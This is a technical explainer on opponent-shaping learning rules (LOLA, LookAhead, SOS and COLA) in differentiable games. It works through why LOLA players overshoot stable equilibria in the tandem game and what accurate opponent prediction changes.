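# Why LOLA leaves stable equilibria, and how stable opponent shaping restores convergence

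## What do LOLA and LookAhead compute, and what counts as a stable outcome?

Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) is a learning rule in which players train together and each tries to influence the others' next learning step. In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), Letcher, Foerster and colleagues showed that two LOLA players can leave a stable equilibrium and settle at a point where both do worse. To fix this, they proposed stable opponent shaping (SOS), which mixes LOLA with a more cautious rule called LookAhead, and proved that SOS converges to stable equilibria from nearby starting points.

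Ordinary machine learning lowers a single number, the loss, by gradient descent, which finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest and takes a small step the other way. Some systems have several losses. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Self-driving cars that learn while sharing a road would have objectives that partly agree and partly conflict. Gradient descent can fail in such settings because each learner's loss shifts whenever another learner changes. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed LOLA to take those changes into account.

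### Games, fixed points and saddles

A differentiable game has n players. Player i controls a parameter vector θᵢ and tries to lower a loss Lᵢ, which must be twice differentiable and may depend on every player's parameters. The losses need not be convex, so the definition covers neural networks.

The simplest kind of player, a naive learner, does gradient descent on its own loss and treats the other players' parameters as fixed. Stacking these gradients for all n players gives the simultaneous gradient, ξ = (∇₁L₁, …, ∇ₙLₙ). When all players are naive learners with the same learning rate α, their joint parameters θ follow the update θ ← θ − αξ.

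With a single player, ξ is the gradient of one function, and small gradient descent steps reduce that function. With several players, ξ is usually not the gradient of any function. Take L₁ = xy and L₂ = −xy, where player 1 sets x and player 2 sets y. This is matching pennies after a change of variables. Here ξ = (y, −x), a vector field that circles the origin, and each naive step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + α². The players therefore spiral away from the origin, the only equilibrium, at any learning rate.

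The derivatives of ξ form the game Hessian H, which describes how each player's gradient changes with both players' parameters. For two players, its top row holds ∇₁₁L₁ and ∇₁₂L₁, and its bottom row holds ∇₂₁L₂ and ∇₂₂L₂. Here ∇₁₂L₁ is the rate at which player 1's gradient ∇₁L₁ changes with θ₂. The two off-diagonal blocks come from different losses, so H is generally not symmetric. The matrix H_o keeps the off-diagonal blocks and replaces the diagonal blocks with zeros, so it contains only the interactions between players.

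The usual solution concept in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a point where no player can lower its own loss by moving alone. With neural networks, one can only hope for a local version, where no player gains from a small move. Letcher and colleagues argued that Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for learners, using an example in which both players have the same loss, L₁ = L₂ = xy. The origin is a Nash equilibrium because player 1's loss stays zero for any x while y = 0, and player 2's stays zero for any y while x = 0. But a learning rule should not stop there, because if the players move together to (t, −t), both losses fall to −t², and they keep falling without limit as t grows.

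The Hessian detects the problem. In this game it has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1 along the diagonal and −1 along the anti-diagonal. Naive learning therefore shrinks the diagonal part of the players' position by a factor 1 − α at each step and stretches the anti-diagonal part by 1 + α, so that almost every starting point leads away. This motivates three definitions:

- A **fixed point** is a point where ξ = 0, so that plain gradient descent stays put.
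- A **stable fixed point** is a fixed point where H is positive semi-definite, meaning that uᵀHu ≥ 0 for every vector u.
- A **strict saddle** is a fixed point where H has an eigenvalue with negative real part.

The flatness of the losses at the origin does not explain the common-loss example. In his master's thesis, *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games* (2018), Letcher gave a variant with L₁ = x²/2 + 2xy and L₂ = y²/2 + 2xy, where a player who moves away from the origin alone is strictly worse off. The eigenvalues are 3 and −1, and both players still reach a loss of −3t²/2 by moving together to (t, −t).

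Stability does not imply Nash either. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) gave a counterexample in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, with losses L₁ = x³ + xy and L₂ = −xy. The origin is a stable fixed point, but player 1 can lower its loss slightly by moving to a small negative x. The paper still counts the origin as a stable outcome because the xy terms dominate near it, so player 2's later moves would punish the deviation. Letcher's thesis had avoided such cases by requiring H to be positive semi-definite in a neighbourhood of the fixed point, which makes every stable fixed point a Nash equilibrium. The SOS paper requires this only at the point itself, so it admits a larger class of fixed points.

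A fixed point is called stable because of a property of H, which does not guarantee that a particular learning rule will converge to it. The origin of the matching-pennies game is stable because uᵀHu is exactly zero there for every u, yet naive learners spiral away from it. Some fixed points are neither stable nor strict saddles. With L₁ = x²/2 + 4xy and L₂ = y²/2, both eigenvalues of H at the origin equal 1, so the origin is not a strict saddle, but uᵀHu is negative for u = (1, −1), so it is not stable either. Naive learning with small steps still converges there. Letcher later noted in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020) that dynamical-systems theory usually reserves "stable fixed point" for points where all eigenvalues have positive real part, and he switched to the term "strict minimum" for points where uᵀHu is strictly positive.

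The convergence theorems for LookAhead and SOS also assume that H is invertible at the fixed point. Without this assumption, gradient descent can start arbitrarily close to a minimum and still not converge to it. For example, every point on the line y = 0 is a minimum of the one-player loss L(x, y) = y², but gradient descent from (x₀, y₀) converges to (x₀, 0), so it reaches the origin only if x₀ = 0. In general, a singular Hessian also does not determine whether a fixed point is a minimum, a maximum or a saddle.

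Even with these conditions, stable fixed points are an imperfect target, as Letcher acknowledges in the thesis. Adding 2y² to L₁ and 2x² to L₂ in the strict Nash example above leaves ξ and H unchanged, because each new term depends only on the opponent's parameter. The origin is therefore still a strict saddle, and naive learners still move away from it along (t, −t). But their losses along that line are now t²/2, which grows without bound, while both losses reach their global minimum at the origin. Any rule that uses only ξ and H treats the two games identically. Letcher kept stable fixed points as the goal because ξ and H characterise them completely, which makes proofs possible.

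### The two updates

Suppose there are two players, and player 1 expects player 2 to take one naive step, Δθ₂ = −α∇₂L₂. A LOLA player lowers the loss it would have after that step,

L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).

For small steps a first-order Taylor expansion replaces this by L₁ + ∇₂L₁ · Δθ₂. The second part measures how well player 2's coming step lines up with player 1's interests. Now differentiate with respect to θ₁. Both factors of the product depend on θ₁, so the product rule yields two pieces besides the ordinary gradient:

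∇₁L₁ − α ∇₁₂L₁ ∇₂L₂ − α ∇₁₂L₂ ∇₂L₁.

Player 1 then moves θ₁ a distance α against this vector.

The term ∇₁L₁ is player 1's own gradient, which a naive learner would use by itself. The term −α ∇₁₂L₁ ∇₂L₂ corrects that gradient for player 2's predicted step. The last term, −α ∇₁₂L₂ ∇₂L₁, is the shaping term. It combines how player 2's gradient changes with θ₁ and how player 1's loss changes with θ₂, and it pushes θ₁ towards values that would make player 2's step reduce player 1's loss.

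The 2017 version of LOLA omitted the response term. Foerster and colleagues wanted to focus on shaping, so they ignored the dependence of ∇₂L₁ on θ₁ when differentiating and left the effect of including it to future work. Letcher restored the term, which SOS requires. His thesis reports virtually the same results for LOLA in the iterated games as the original paper, so LOLA's success there did not depend on omitting the term.

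LookAhead comes from one change in what player 1 assumes. It still predicts player 2's step, but it computes that step from the current parameters and holds it constant while differentiating. In code this takes a single "stop-gradient" instruction, which leaves a quantity's value alone and treats its derivative as zero. The shaping term disappears, and player 1 follows

∇₁L₁ − α ∇₁₂L₁ ∇₂L₂.

A LookAhead player, in other words, prepares for the opponent's next move and makes no attempt to influence it.

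LookAhead is older than LOLA. In *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, Zhang and Lesser (2010) had players adjust to a forecast of the opponent's strategy. They proved that strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player games with two actions each, provided the forecast does not reach too far ahead. Strategies still converge if only one player forecasts and the other uses plain gradient ascent. Letcher arrived at the rule independently, found the earlier paper afterwards, and named the rule LookAhead.

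Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) proved in *COLA* that the simplified linear form of competitive gradient descent, a method by Schäfer and Anandkumar, is LookAhead. Schäfer and Anandkumar had taken this form to be the same as LOLA, but it contains no opponent shaping.

Writing all the players' updates as one vector makes the comparison compact. The own gradients stack into ξ and the response terms into −αH_oξ. If χ stands for the stacked shaping parts, so that its entry for player 1 is ∇₁₂L₂ ∇₂L₁, then

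LookAhead = (I − αH_o)ξ,

LOLA = (I − αH_o)ξ − αχ,

where I is the identity matrix. With more than two players, each one sums its response and shaping terms over all its opponents, and the formulas keep this form. LookAhead is a matrix times ξ, so it vanishes wherever ξ does. The shaping term χ contains ∇₂L₁, player 1's stake in the other player's parameters, and ξ being zero puts no constraint on that quantity.

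On the matching-pennies game, L₁ = xy and L₂ = −xy, one can work out all three rules by hand:

| Rule | Vector the players step against | Factor on squared distance from the origin | Factor at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | (y, −x) | 1 + α² | 1.0100 |
| LookAhead | (y + αx, −x + αy) | 1 − α² + α⁴ | 0.9901 |
| LOLA | (y + 2αx, −x + 2αy) | 1 − 3α² + 4α⁴ | 0.9704 |

The response term turns the outward spiral into an inward one. In this game, the shaping term happens to point the same way and roughly triples the inward pull. It also shrinks to zero at the origin, which makes this game a favorable case for LOLA.

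In the formulas, α is both the size of a player's own step and the size of the step it expects from the opponent, which Willi and colleagues call the look-ahead rate. Foerster and colleagues allowed the two to differ, whereas the SOS paper uses one α for both. With a single α, the response and shaping terms carry a factor of α² once a player multiplies the whole vector by its learning rate, so at a small α LOLA is hardly distinguishable from naive learning. Letcher's thesis therefore suggests that practitioners may want a look-ahead rate well above the true one.

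In its exact form, LOLA also requires player 1 to know the opponent's parameters and the derivatives of the opponent's loss, though Foerster and colleagues tested a version that estimates the parameters from observed behaviour. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists two further weaknesses: the second derivatives are noisy when a player has to estimate them from samples, and the rule accounts only for the immediate effect on the opponent's next update.

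### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard test for these rules is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two prisoners either cooperates by staying silent or defects by betraying the other. If both cooperate, each serves one year; if both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three. Each prisoner's loss is the number of years served. Defecting saves a prisoner one year whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round.

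In the iterated game, the round repeats forever, and each round counts γ = 0.96 times as much as the one before. Players remember only the previous round, so a strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening move, and one for each possible previous round (both cooperated, only I did, only the other did, neither did). Foerster and colleagues justified the short memory with Press and Dyson's result that a player with a good one-round strategy can in effect force the whole game to be played with one-round memory.

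Two such strategies turn the game into a Markov chain on four outcomes, and the loss has a closed form. Let p₀ hold the probabilities of the four outcomes in the opening round, let P hold the probabilities of passing from each outcome to the next, and let ℓ = (1, 3, 0, 2) list player 1's years for mutual cooperation, lone cooperation, lone defection and mutual defection. Player 1's average loss per round, with the discounting included, is

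L₁ = (1 − γ) p₀ᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹ℓ.

This is a smooth function of the ten probabilities, so the iterated prisoner's dilemma is a differentiable game. A computer can therefore compute ξ, H_o and χ exactly, without sampling.

Repeating the game creates new equilibria. If both players always defect, each has a loss of 2 per round, and neither can improve alone. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and then copies the opponent's previous move, so two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, at a loss of 1 each per round. Because tit-for-tat cooperates only conditionally, a player who always defects against it has a loss of 0 in the first round and 2 in every later one. The discounted average is 0.96 × 2 = 1.92, which is worse than the loss of 1 from cooperating.

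Naive learners rarely find this. Early in training, the opponent's strategy is close to random and hardly reacts to the other player's moves, so the gradient favours defection, which saves a year in prison, and both players drift to mutual defection. A LOLA player also accounts for how its own strategy affects what the opponent will learn. If it rewards cooperation and answers defection with defection, the opponent's next learning step tends towards cooperation, which lowers the LOLA player's loss.

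In the original experiment, over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA players ended with an average loss of 1.06, compared with 1.98 for pairs of naive learners. The LOLA players' behaviour matched tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, and the naive learners' matched it 20.8% of the time. The 20.8% is little evidence of tit-for-tat play, because a player who always defects would score 20% by matching tit-for-tat in one of the five situations, the one after mutual defection. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reports losses from a fresh run of 1.04 for LOLA and 1.98 for naive learners.

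LOLA drew attention because its players learned to reciprocate without being programmed to. Earlier systems that cooperated in such dilemmas were often built to do so, for example by training one cooperative and one defecting policy and adding a rule for switching between them. Each LOLA player minimizes only its own loss, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the researchers' surprise when these players learned tit-for-tat. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to model other minds* (2017), led with the same result and described the strategies as self-interested yet collaborative. The reciprocity comes from the shaping term, since LookAhead players, which lack it, mostly defect in these dilemmas.

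## Why does LOLA push players off a stable equilibrium?

The shaping term that leads LOLA players to reciprocate also pushes them away from equilibria. At a fixed point, the LookAhead part of the update vanishes, leaving only the shaping term, −αχ. The next step therefore moves the parameters by α²χ, even if each player's parameters are already the best reply to the other's.

For player 1, the entry of χ is ∇₁₂L₂ ∇₂L₁. With one parameter per player, it is non-zero whenever player 1's parameter affects the gradient that player 2 follows and player 2's parameter affects player 1's loss. Both conditions can hold at a Nash equilibrium. Neither player can gain there by moving its own parameter, but each would usually benefit if the other player moved in the right direction. A LOLA player therefore shifts its own parameter to try to change the opponent's predicted step, which is zero at the equilibrium,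 into one that lowers the LOLA player's loss.

Both LOLA players can gain from leaving an equilibrium, as they do in Letcher's variant of matching pennies, but in the tandem game both lose.

### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues describe two riders on a tandem bicycle who face opposite directions. Rider 1 pedals with force x and rider 2 with force y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. The bicycle moves smoothly only if one rider's forward push matches the other's backward push, so that x + y is close to zero. But pedalling forwards is easier, and each rider would rather leave the backward pedalling to the other. The losses are

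L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

Let s = x + y. Both riders have the same gradient, 2(s − 1), so the fixed points form the line s = 1. Every entry of H is 2, so uᵀHu = 2(u₁ + u₂)². This is never negative, so every fixed point is stable. Each is also a Nash equilibrium, since for a given y, rider 1's loss is a parabola in x with its lowest point at x = 1 − y. H is singular because both gradients stay at zero along the line. The convergence theorems require an invertible H, so they do not strictly cover this game, but it is simple enough to solve by hand.

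It helps to rewrite the losses as

L₁ = s(s − 1) − (x − y) and L₂ = s(s − 1) + (x − y).

Both riders' losses include s(s − 1), while x − y is added to one rider's loss and subtracted from the other's. When both riders use the same rule, whether naive learning, LookAhead or LOLA, x and y always change by the same amount, so x − y stays constant. We can therefore compare the rules by s(s − 1) alone.

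This shared loss is 0 at equilibrium and reaches its minimum of −1/4 at s = 1/2. So the riders already push harder at equilibrium than is best for them together, and LOLA makes them push even harder.

Suppose the riders are at s = 1 and rider 1 considers pushing forward by a small extra δ. Its own loss is flat in x at this point, so the push alone would raise that loss by only δ². The push would also raise rider 2's gradient from 0 to 2δ, and a naive rider 2 would respond by lowering y by 2αδ. Rider 1's loss falls by about 2 for each unit that y falls, so the predicted reduction from this response is about 4αδ. This exceeds δ² when δ is small, so the push appears to lower rider 1's loss overall.

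Rider 2 makes the same calculation. At α = 0.1, each rider's first LOLA step from the equilibrium is a push of 0.04. Rider 1 predicts that y will fall by 0.008 and its own loss by about 0.015. Instead, y rises by 0.04, s reaches 1.08, and each rider's loss rises by about 0.086.

Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant because each player pushes on, expecting the other to give way. This expectation could fail because the opponent is not a naive learner, or because even a naive learner would respond only one step later. Researchers have disagreed about which reason matters.

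The failed prediction does not correct itself. At the next step each rider again assumes that the other will retreat, and again pushes. What eventually stops them is their own gradient, 2(s − 1), which grows as s rises. For each rider, the own gradient, the response term and the shaping term add up to

2(s − 1) − 4α(s − 1) − 4αs = 2[(1 − 4α)s − (1 − 2α)].

This is zero on the line

s = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α),

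which lies 2α/(1 − 4α) beyond the equilibrium. At α = 0.1 the resting line is s = 4/3, where the shared cost is 4/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. Since x − y has not changed, each rider ends up exactly 4/9 worse off than naive learning would have left it from the same starting point.

The experimental results match the algebra. Letcher and colleagues trained LOLA players 300 times at α = 0.1, drawing the starting parameters from a normal distribution around the origin. Their losses averaged 4/9, compared with 0 for SOS players.

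Letcher had used the same construction in his thesis, in a game called the "humility game", with losses L₁ = (x + y)²/2 − 10x and L₂ = (x + y)²/2 − 10y. Its equilibria lie on x + y = 10. At α = 0.05, two LOLA players who start with x = y settle at about 5.28 each instead of 5, and each has a loss of about 3 instead of 0. Measuring x and y in units of ten turns the humility game into the tandem game, with losses fifty times as large and half the effective learning rate.

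### When the opponent does give way

Pushing lowers the LOLA player's loss when the opponent really is a naive learner. If rider 1 uses LOLA and rider 2 is naive, the pair never comes to rest, because rider 2 stops only at s = 1 and rider 1 does not stop there. At α = 0.1, the sum s settles at 1.125, while x rises and y falls by 0.025 at every step. Rider 1's loss falls by 0.05 per step without limit, and rider 2's loss rises at the same rate. Rider 1 is right that rider 2 will retreat, although its prediction is wrong in the details.

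In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) simulated LOLA against SOS in the tandem game, with 100 runs for each pairing and all rates at 0.1. Two SOS players did better than two LOLA players, but a LOLA player exploited an SOS player, and LOLA was the better choice whichever rule the opponent used. People who each choose a learning rule for their own player therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to choose LOLA even though both would be better off if neither did. So the overshoot in self-play is not by itself a reason to abandon LOLA unilaterally.

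### How the damage depends on the look-ahead rate

The overshoot shrinks with α, to about 0.02 at α = 0.01. Letcher and colleagues reject a tiny α as a remedy because it would slow learning. They assume that the learning rate and the look-ahead rate are equal. The position of the resting line depends only on the look-ahead rate, so combining a small look-ahead rate with a large learning rate would bring the riders close to the equilibrium quickly. But they would then hardly shape each other, and shaping is the reason for using LOLA.

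For positive rates, (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α) exceeds 1 only when α is below 1/4. The paper's appendix, however, states that it exceeds 1 for all α > 0, and the main text states that LOLA can only converge to worse outcomes for any α. At α = 1/4 the denominator is zero and there is no resting line. Above 1/4 the line is on the other side of the equilibrium (at s = 0 when α = 1/2, for example), but LOLA players do not converge to it.

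To see why, consider the loss that rider 1 actually minimises, which is its own loss after rider 2's predicted step, in the first-order approximation:

(1 − 4α)s² + 4αs − 2x.

The predicted loss, as a function of x, is a parabola that opens upwards when α is below 1/4, so one amount of pushing minimises it. At α = 1/4 the squared term disappears, and the predicted loss keeps falling as x rises. Above 1/4 the parabola opens downwards, with its peak on the resting line. In that case, two riders who start at equilibrium push forwards for ever, faster and faster, and their real losses grow without bound.

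A smaller learning rate does not help. If β is the riders' learning rate and α their look-ahead rate, each update multiplies the distance from the resting line by 1 − 4β(1 − 4α). When α exceeds 1/4, this factor is greater than 1 for every positive β. The paper does not contain this calculation, but it follows directly from the paper's update. It is consistent with experiments by Willi and colleagues, in which LOLA failed to converge in the tandem game at a high look-ahead rate.

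The limit of 1/4 is specific to this game and depends on the scale of the losses; in the humility game, the limit is 1/2. Researchers have used large rates, however. Letcher and colleagues followed Foerster and colleagues in setting α = 1 in the iterated prisoner's dilemma so that the shaping term would have a noticeable effect.

One might suspect that the first-order approximation causes the whole failure. Hutter's calculation shows otherwise. He let each player differentiate its loss after the opponent's predicted step exactly, without a Taylor expansion, and found that the players come to rest at

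s = (1 − 2α + 4α²)/(1 − 2α)²,

where α is the look-ahead rate. This equals 1 + 2α/(1 − 2α)², so it is above 1 for every positive α except 1/2, where the formula breaks down. At that rate each rider predicts that the other will cancel any push completely, so pushing looks free and neither finds a reason to stop. The claim that LOLA always overshoots is therefore closer to the truth for the exact rule than for the approximate one that Letcher and colleagues analysed.

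| Look-ahead rate α | Resting s, approximate LOLA | Average loss | Resting s, exact LOLA | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.021 | 0.021 | 1.021 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | 1.125 | 0.141 | 1.123 | 0.139 |
| 0.10 | 1.333 | 0.444 | 1.313 | 0.410 |
| 0.20 | 3.000 | 6.000 | 2.111 | 2.346 |
| 0.25 | none | grows without bound | 3.000 | 6.000 |

Exact and approximate LOLA are nearly the same at small look-ahead rates. At larger rates, the approximation makes the overshoot worse and can also change the outcome. Willi and colleagues tested both versions in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. At high look-ahead rates, the approximate LOLA players crashed, while the exact ones swerved. Chicken was the only game in their tests where the two versions learned different behaviour.

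### Games in which the failure cannot occur

The tandem game is close to a game in which LOLA works well. Let φ = s² − 2s. Then

L₁ = φ + 2y and L₂ = φ + 2x.

If both riders had only the loss φ, they would have identical interests, and LOLA players at s = 1 would stay there. The terms 2y and 2x represent the harm each rider's pushing does to the other. Like the terms added to the strict Nash example earlier, they leave ξ and H unchanged, so naive learners and LookAhead players behave exactly as they would with φ alone.

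The terms remain in χ because χ contains the derivative of rider 1's loss with respect to y. That derivative is 2(s − 1) + 2, which equals 2 when s = 1. These terms cause all of the displacement in the tandem game. Letcher calls them "pure opponent" terms and considers LOLA's sensitivity to them a potential strength, since they can determine whether an equilibrium is worth keeping.

In a fully cooperative game, all players have the same loss. Player 1's stake in player 2's parameters, ∇₂L₁, is then the same as player 2's own gradient, ∇₂L₂, which is zero at every fixed point. No player wants another to move, so there is nothing to shape. Working through the definition of χ gives χ = H_oξ, and the update becomes

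LOLA = (I − 2αH_o)ξ.

This is LookAhead with twice the look-ahead rate, for any number of players. Letcher's convergence proof for LookAhead therefore also applies to LOLA, if α is at most half as large as the LookAhead proof allows.

In a two-player zero-sum game, L₁ = −L₂, so ∇₂L₁ is the negative of player 2's own gradient. Player 1 would like player 2 to do the opposite of what player 2 wants. At a fixed point player 2's gradient is zero, and player 1 has no preference either, to first order. Here χ = −H_oᵀξ, where H_oᵀ is the transpose of H_o, and

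LOLA = (I − αH_o + αH_oᵀ)ξ.

Letcher noticed that this is the same as symplectic gradient adjustment, an earlier rule that corrects ξ's tendency to make players circle an equilibrium. That explains the strong inward pull in the matching-pennies game. He proved that LOLA converges locally to stable fixed points in both classes of game when α is small enough and H is invertible.

The result for zero-sum games does not extend beyond two players. Suppose the tandem game gains a bystander whose loss is −(L₁ + L₂) and whose parameter affects no one's loss. The three losses now sum to zero, but the riders' updates are unchanged, so they overshoot just as far. With three players, y's effect on rider 1's loss no longer has to be the opposite of its effect on rider 2's, because the bystander's loss can bring the total to zero.

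Letcher's experiments with iterated matching pennies fit the two-player result. Across 300 runs at α = 1, LOLA players always converged to the only equilibrium, in which each plays heads half the time, while naive learners never did. This goes beyond the theorem, which covers only small α and starting points near the equilibrium.

Generative adversarial networks in their original form are two-player zero-sum games, so LOLA should be able to stay at a stable fixed point. But when Letcher and colleagues trained such networks on a mixture of Gaussians, they noticed that LOLA often moved away from the correct distribution after 8,000 to 10,000 iterations. They suggested that LOLA keeps trying to exploit the opponent's learning, but did not test this. The observation does not contradict the theorem, because a real training run may use too large a step or have a singular H, and practitioners often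 give the two networks losses that do not sum to zero.

The failure therefore occurs mainly in games of mixed motives, where players' interests neither coincide nor oppose each other exactly. In these games, a player may gain nothing by changing its own parameters but still gain if the other player's parameters change. The iterated prisoner's dilemma also has mixed motives, yet LOLA does well in it, probably partly because of how the players represent their strategies. Each parameter is the log-odds of cooperating, and when the probability is already close to 0 or 1, a change in the log-odds hardly alters it. The derivatives in χ therefore shrink towards zero near strategies such as tit-for-tat, which always cooperate or always defect in a given situation. The tandem game has no such limits on x and y, so the shaping term keeps its full strength at the equilibrium.

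## Is the cause a wrong model of the opponent or a response expected too soon?

Letcher's thesis gives two reasons why LOLA players are wrong to expect each other to give way. First, each player assumes its opponent is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. Second, each player expects to influence the opponent's current step, but the opponent can only react to a change in parameters one step later.

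Player 1 predicts that player 2 will take a naive learner's step, Δθ₂ = −α∇₂L₂. The timing mistake comes when player 1 differentiates this step with respect to θ₁, as if player 2 would compute its gradient at player 1's new parameters. Both players actually compute their steps from the same current parameters and then move together. Letcher thought this mistake was mostly harmless in practice. If the steps are small, the opponent's parameters hardly change from one step to the next, so a move meant to shape the current step shapes the following one almost as well.

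If LOLA leaves stable equilibria because players have a wrong model of their opponents, then players who predict each other correctly should stay at one. If the cause is that players expect a response too soon, better predictions will not keep them there as long as they differentiate through those predictions. The thesis attributes the failure to both, but mainly to the shaping term. In the SOS paper, Letcher and colleagues emphasize the timing.

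### Higher-order LOLA

An obvious repair is to predict a LOLA step instead of a naive one. Foerster and colleagues called this second-order LOLA, and the idea extends to any order. Let h₁ⁿ be the step that an n-th order player 1 takes. Then

h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ)],

and likewise for player 2. Order 0 is naive learning, order 1 is LOLA, and a player of order 2 assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. Second-order LOLA requires third derivatives of the losses, which are very noisy when players have to estimate them from samples.

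Foerster and colleagues tested a second-order player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma to see whether players would enter an arms race of ever higher orders. Against a LOLA player, the second-order player had an average loss of 1.17, compared with 1.04 for another LOLA player. The LOLA opponent's loss also rose, from 1.04 to 1.14. The researchers took this as a sign that LOLA players have no reason to move to a higher order, but they did not test two second-order players against each other.

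Letcher tested second-order players in the humility game, at α = 0.05. They settled at about 5.23 each, with a loss of about 2.4, compared with about 3 for LOLA players and 0 at the equilibrium. One might have expected a smaller loss, with each player foreseeing the other's overshoot and holding back.

This result fits both explanations. Two second-order players still misjudge each other, because each expects a first-order opponent, and the same mismatch occurs at every finite order. They also still differentiate through the opponent's predicted step.

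A variant in the thesis comes closer to separating the two explanations. A "soft" second-order player predicts the same LOLA step but treats that step as constant when differentiating, as LookAhead does with a naive step. In the humility game, soft second-order players end with slightly negative losses, so both do better than at the symmetric equilibrium. Their prediction is still wrong, but the harm disappears when they stop differentiating through it.

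Letcher also proved a general version for two players. Suppose that soft second-order players leave a Nash equilibrium and that the blocks ∇₁₂L₁ and ∇₂₁L₂ are invertible. Then both losses fall on that step if α is small enough. At the equilibrium, player 1's own gradient is zero, and it moves only in response to the LOLA step it predicts for player 2. This response is

−α³ ∇₁₂L₁ (∇₁₂L₁)ᵀ ∇₁L₂.

The matrix multiplying ∇₁L₂ is positive definite, so player 1's move lowers player 2's loss. This move has no first-order effect on player 1's own loss, because player 1 starts at a best reply. Player 2's move lowers player 1's loss in the same way. In the tandem game, each rider expects the other to push and eases off to accommodate this.

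Soft second-order players leave stable fixed points because the step they predict contains the opponent's shaping term, but they do not hurt each other. Failing to preserve an equilibrium is therefore a separate fault from arrogant behavior, although LOLA shows both in the tandem game.

### Players who predict each other correctly

Willi and colleagues tested the false-model explanation directly. They asked what happens when each player's prediction matches the step that the other actually takes. Let f₁ and f₂ be the players' update functions, which give each player's step at any joint parameters. The pair is consistent if, at every point,

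f₁ = −α∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))],

f₂ = −α∇₂[L₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂)].

Each player now lowers the loss it will have after the opponent's actual step, so neither models the other as a simpler learner than it is. If the higher-order LOLA steps and their derivatives converge as the order rises, the limit satisfies these equations. The steps do not converge in the tandem game at α = 1, where the n-th order step is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + s), with s = x + y, because the step grows with n.

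Willi and colleagues therefore trained two neural networks to satisfy the equations directly, a method they called consistent LOLA (COLA). In the tandem game at α = 0.1, the mismatch between the two sides of the equations was 0.08 for LOLA, about 0.000002 for sixth-order LOLA, and less than one trillionth for COLA. COLA players still did not settle on the stable line s = 1.

The paper also proves that accuracy is not enough. Its Proposition 4.6 states that a consistent pair of updates can abandon every stable fixed point of a game. The proof uses the tandem game at α = 1, with both riders following

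f = −2(s + 1).

Adding this step, f, to y changes x + y from s to −(s + 2), so rider 1's predicted loss is (s + 2)² − 2x. The derivative of that loss in x is 2(s + 1), and its negative is f, so f is consistent. But s = 1 at every stable fixed point, so f = −4 there and both riders leave.

This example is correct but a little artificial, because the riders never settle. Each joint step triples their distance from s = −1 and moves them to the other side. The paper gives a better-behaved consistent update for the same game, f = −(s − 2)/2, in its proof that consistent solutions are not unique. This update also fails to preserve the equilibria, since at s = 1 each rider pushes forward by 1/2. The pair reaches s = 2 in one step and stays there.

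The second part of the proposition is that, for every α > 0, no linear consistent update in the tandem game preserves more than one stable fixed point. If a linear update is zero at two points of the line s = 1, it is zero along the whole line and must have the form a(s − 1). The consistency equations then require a = 0, but an update that never moves a player is not consistent either.

### How much harm accuracy removes

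Willi and colleagues do not calculate the riders' losses, but their equations determine them. Suppose both riders follow the same linear update, f(s) = cs + d. The consistency equation becomes

cs + d = −2α[(1 + c)(s + cs + d) − 1].

Matching the coefficients of s gives c = −2α(1 + c)², and matching the constants gives d = 2α/(1 + 2α(1 + c)). The riders rest where f(s) = 0, which simplifies to s = 1/(1 + c). Substituting c = 1/s − 1 into the equation for c leaves

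s² − s − 2α = 0.

The positive root attracts the riders at every α, and the negative root repels them. At α = 0.1 they settle at about s = 1.17, and at α = 1 they settle at s = 2. Their average loss there is s(s − 1), which equals 2α.

At α = 0.1, LOLA players lose 4/9 each on average, or 0.41 under exact LOLA, the rule that the consistency equations extend. Accurate prediction removes about half of this loss. At α = 0.25 it removes most of the loss, reducing it from 6 under exact LOLA to 0.5. At α = 0.01 it makes almost no difference, with exact LOLA players losing 0.021 and accurate players 0.020. The false model therefore makes the overshoot worse at high look-ahead rates, but at low rates nearly all of the harm remains even when players predict accurately.

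Losses do not fall steadily as predictions improve. At α = 0.1, exact second-order riders lose 0.14 each and third-order riders lose 0.23, and the losses at higher orders approach 0.20, alternating above and below it. Second-order riders misjudge each other but still lose less than riders who make no mistake. In the humility game, accurate players would lose about 2.5 each, so accuracy would not have improved on the second-order players' loss of 2.4.

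The proposition leaves open whether a curved update could be consistent and still preserve the equilibria. In the tandem game it cannot, at least if both riders use the same update and it depends only on s. For such an update, the consistency equation is

f = −2α[(s + f)(1 + f′) − 1],

where f′ is the slope of f. Suppose f(1) = 0, so that the riders stay at equilibrium. Following the solution from s = 1 towards smaller s, one finds that s + f reaches zero at some s greater than −2α. At that point the equation would require f = 2α, but s + f = 0 means f = −s, which is less than 2α. The solution breaks down there, so no update of this kind satisfies the equation everywhere.

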